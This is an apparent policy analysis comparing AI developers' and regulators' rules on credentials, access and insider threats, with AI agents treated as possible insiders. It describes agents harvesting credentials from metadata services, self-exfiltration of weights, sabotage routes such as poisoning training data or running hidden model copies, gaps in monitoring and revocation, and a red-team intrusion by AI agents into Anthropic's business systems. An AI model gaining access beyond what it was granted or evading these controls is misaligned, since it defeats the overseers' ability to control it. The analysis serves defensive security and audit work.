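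Anthropic sets dated goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements. It also thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so some of these improvements could still be unfinished when the company most needs them.

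The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and METR still listed it in its December 2025 comparison. For models with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI commits to least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs), a second login factor, strict control of employees' devices and independent security audits. Under a separate part of the framework, on misaligned models, OpenAI can argue that a model is safe by showing, for example, that the surrounding system prevents it from doing severe harm. This is a control argument, but the framework doesn't connect it to the rules on access. The remedies OpenAI published after July 2026 are mostly about isolation.

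Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, recommending SL2 for a model that helps attackers make weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. The framework has no credential rules of its own. It treats misalignment as a category of risk.

### The European code and NIST's guidance

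The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. Signatories agree to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and those must include insiders.

An appendix to the Code says companies should restrict the sharing of accounts and devices, require a second login factor and adopt zero-trust design. Only people and software that need access to unreleased model weights should have it, and the company should review that access at least every six months. A company may substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose.

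The Code explicitly treats models as insider threats. It asks companies to protect weights from theft or sabotage by insiders, including self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. It suggests sandboxes, such as virtual machines, to prevent self-exfiltration, but doesn't ask companies to check which credentials are readable inside them.

NIST's guidance applies to computer systems in general. Its *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) says a request should not be trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The system grants access for one session at a time, with only the privileges the task requires, and access to one resource doesn't automatically give access to another. A company that fully applied these rules would break most of the chains that give agents more effective access than anyone intended. In the same document, NIST warns that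 attackers might trick software agents into misusing their privileges, and that an agent might need only an API key for a task where a person would need a second authentication factor.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, revised in 2025, are more precise, but they cover how people log in, not authentication between machines. At the highest of three assurance levels, a person must use a key that can't be copied off its device and must log in again at least every twelve hours. Under the guidelines, organisations should make people change passwords only when there is evidence of compromise, not on a schedule. That rule is reasonable for a memorised password backed by a second factor, but it would be a poor one for a service account's password in a settings file. NIST's project on identity for AI agents, which began in 2026, is meant to address some of what the guidelines leave out.

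### The documents compared

The table covers the current Anthropic documents, the two frameworks in the versions METR compared, the European code and the two NIST publications. "None" means the documents set no specific rule, though the company may still have such a practice.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Policy: July 2026; Roadmap: October 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 | July 2025 | 2020 and 2025 |
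| Lifetime | Access to weights expires; no general limit | None | None | None, but reviews of access to weights every six months | Access by session; twelve-hour limit on the most secure logins |
| Scope | Least privilege by role | Least privilege | Only through RAND's levels | Only people and software that need the weights | Least privilege for each task |
| Sharing | Some shared services retired | None | None | Restrict shared accounts | None for programs' credentials |
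| Storage | API keys kept out of test sandboxes | None in the framework | None | Secure hardware for keys that encrypt weights | Keys that cannot be copied, at the highest level |
| Metadata services | None | None | None | None | None |
| Revocation | No deadline | No deadline | None | No deadline | Prompt, after a compromise |
| The developer's own AI as a possible misuser | Yes, mainly through monitoring | Yes, but apart from the security controls | Yes, under misalignment | Yes, as an insider threat | Warns that attackers could manipulate agents |

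The rows on lifetime and scope are the fullest, but the firmest rules there protect weights or apply to people logging in. For example, Anthropic's expiring permissions would not limit a service account that an agent uses to install packages. Least privilege appears in almost every framework, but it is hard to check because it sets no numerical limit. Hugging Face's storage component needed some permissions, and only a review of that component would have revealed that it had too many.

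None of the documents mentions metadata services. This is understandable in a framework of a few dozen pages, since the right setting depends on the cloud provider and may change within a year. But agents in the July incident collected credentials from metadata services at both companies, and a general rule would have covered these services without naming any product. For instance, a developer could promise never to run model-written code where it can obtain the host machine's identity.

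No developer in the table has published how quickly it can revoke an agent's credentials, or whether it practises doing so. This is a more serious omission, because a control argument depends on stopping an agent in time.

### Protection against theft and protection against an AI inside

Some protections against weight theft do almost nothing to stop the theft or misuse of credentials. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the weights are large. At ten million bits per second, copying a trillion bytes of weights would take more than nine days, giving staff time to notice, but copying a 40-character API key would take less than a thousandth of a second. The limit also wouldn't stop an agent that uses a key inside the company, because the agent doesn't need to send anything out.

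METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight routes to harm that the company considered. Only self-exfiltration involves taking the weights out. The others include inserting hidden flaws into code, poisoning the training data of future models and running a hidden copy of the model inside the company. For these, an agent might need write access to a repository or permission to start jobs, which rules about reading weights would not necessarily restrict.

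Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, an exclusion added in version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025. The policy defines them as insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent working on a training cluster with a researcher's permissions would belong to this group, however simple or well behaved it was.

The frameworks do address AI insiders. The EU Code explicitly mentions them, Anthropic plans to search its records for them, and Google DeepMind has built a research programme around them. In August, Anthropic listed its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks its security must now address. Some older controls also help. An agent that has taken over an engineer's login can't obtain Anthropic's weights alone, because a second person must approve the request.

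The frameworks mostly do not connect the threat of an AI insider to their rules on access. They use monitoring and sandboxes to address the AI insider, while their detailed access rules are for employees who want to reach the model weights. Neither set of measures covers the credentials that an agent could pick up during ordinary work.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that stronger security should start with models in internal use, partly because some of them have access to training infrastructure and outsiders know least about them. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry protect against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

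### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers and disclosed the exercise on 26 October.

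The agents got in through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. According to Cathedral's draft report, they gained access to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models. The report argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that US companies should treat the result as a warning.

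Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, HR and IT systems. They saw some business contact details and basic user account records, but no source code, model weights or conversations with its models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), relaying a Washington Post report, adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws. The company notified federal officials.

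Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. No independent party has settled whether Cathedral acted properly.

The often-repeated twelve-hour figure depends on when the count begins. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into the company's own software and failed. Anthropic's monitoring also flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off access the same day. If both statements are right, Anthropic's own software held up well and its detection was reasonably fast, though not fast enough to keep the agents away from internal messages.

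Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the Post and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered applications from outside suppliers a difficult risk for every company, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic's protections worked if the test is whether model weights were stolen. Its policy recommends central control of third-party applications as a precaution against such theft. But the Slack messages about advanced models are the kind of material that RAND's 2026 report covers, and business systems can also contain credentials, as Cloudflare found in its support cases after the Drift theft. Exposed credentials would matter more to a control argument than the salaries, but neither side has named the software or the flaws, so it's unclear whether any stored credentials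 were within reach.

### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic says it redacts parts of its Roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. Its policy adds legal duties and personal privacy as grounds for redacting Risk Reports. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly.

The security reason for redacting the Roadmap is a good one, because a list of systems that still accept old passwords would help attackers immediately and the public very little. Redaction is weaker protection against Anthropic's own AI, because the company shares the unredacted Roadmap with all full-time employees, and an internal agent that can search company documents might be able to read it too.

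Developers could publish more about their credential practices without identifying a system or a flaw. For example, a company could state the maximum lifetime of any credential an agent can hold, the proportion of agent runs that have their own identity, and how long it took to revoke an agent's access in the latest drill. A bad figure might attract attackers or embarrass the company, which is perhaps why developers prefer to publish principles.

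Published accounts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The August report's account of the company's security therefore predates both the discovery of the incidents in Anthropic's own tests and the Cathedral intrusion.

### The case for outside audit

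Without outside checks, a developer judges its own safety argument. Anthropic's policy asks for "a strong argument" that risks are under control. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is strong, and he doubts that people should trust every other developer to do the same. An auditor could see the confidential details and report whether the conclusion follows from them, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

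Anthropic holds general security certifications such as ISO 27001, some of which required audits, and hires outside specialists to test its security by attacking its systems. Earlier auditors of its ASL-3 controls suggested important design improvements. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed the procedures in its policy, but not whether the results were safe.

Reviews of Risk Reports come closer to what a control argument needs. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is useful scrutiny of the company's reasoning, but it doesn't include an inspection of its servers, so reviewers still have to take the company's word that agents have least privilege.

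Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers make this gap more likely. They require expertise in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, but not in infrastructure security. Anthropic can divide a report among specialists, so it could appoint a security firm for the relevant sections. Full outside review is mandatory only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that can automate AI research, though the trust that helps govern the company can request it at any time.

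An audit designed for a control argument would begin inside an agent's sandbox. The auditor would work out what the agent can actually access and compare that with the permissions the company believes it granted. The auditor would then ask staff to revoke one agent's access and time how long it takes. This is more intrusive than checking documents, and it creates a new risk because the auditor's account would need broad access, which would make it worth stealing. A short-lived, read-only account would reduce that risk.

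### The training delay and the White House deadlines

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

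Six weeks is long enough for serious work on credentials, since the UK's Ministry of Justice replaced every secret on its cloud platform in about four weeks, but Anthropic also has alignment to work on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, most of the benefit must come from what engineers fix during the delay. A completed list of fixes would be better evidence for a control argument than the length of the delay.

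Under deadlines set by the US government, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

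The standards could supply much of what the existing frameworks lack, such as a maximum lifetime for agents' credentials or a time limit for revoking them, or they could be another list of principles. Much will depend on whether they treat the developer's own AI as an insider, because that determines whether an auditor examines the credentials that AI can reach. The auditors may also lack independence, since the companies will hire them. In its rules for reviewers, Anthropic warns against relying on organisations whose revenue depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.
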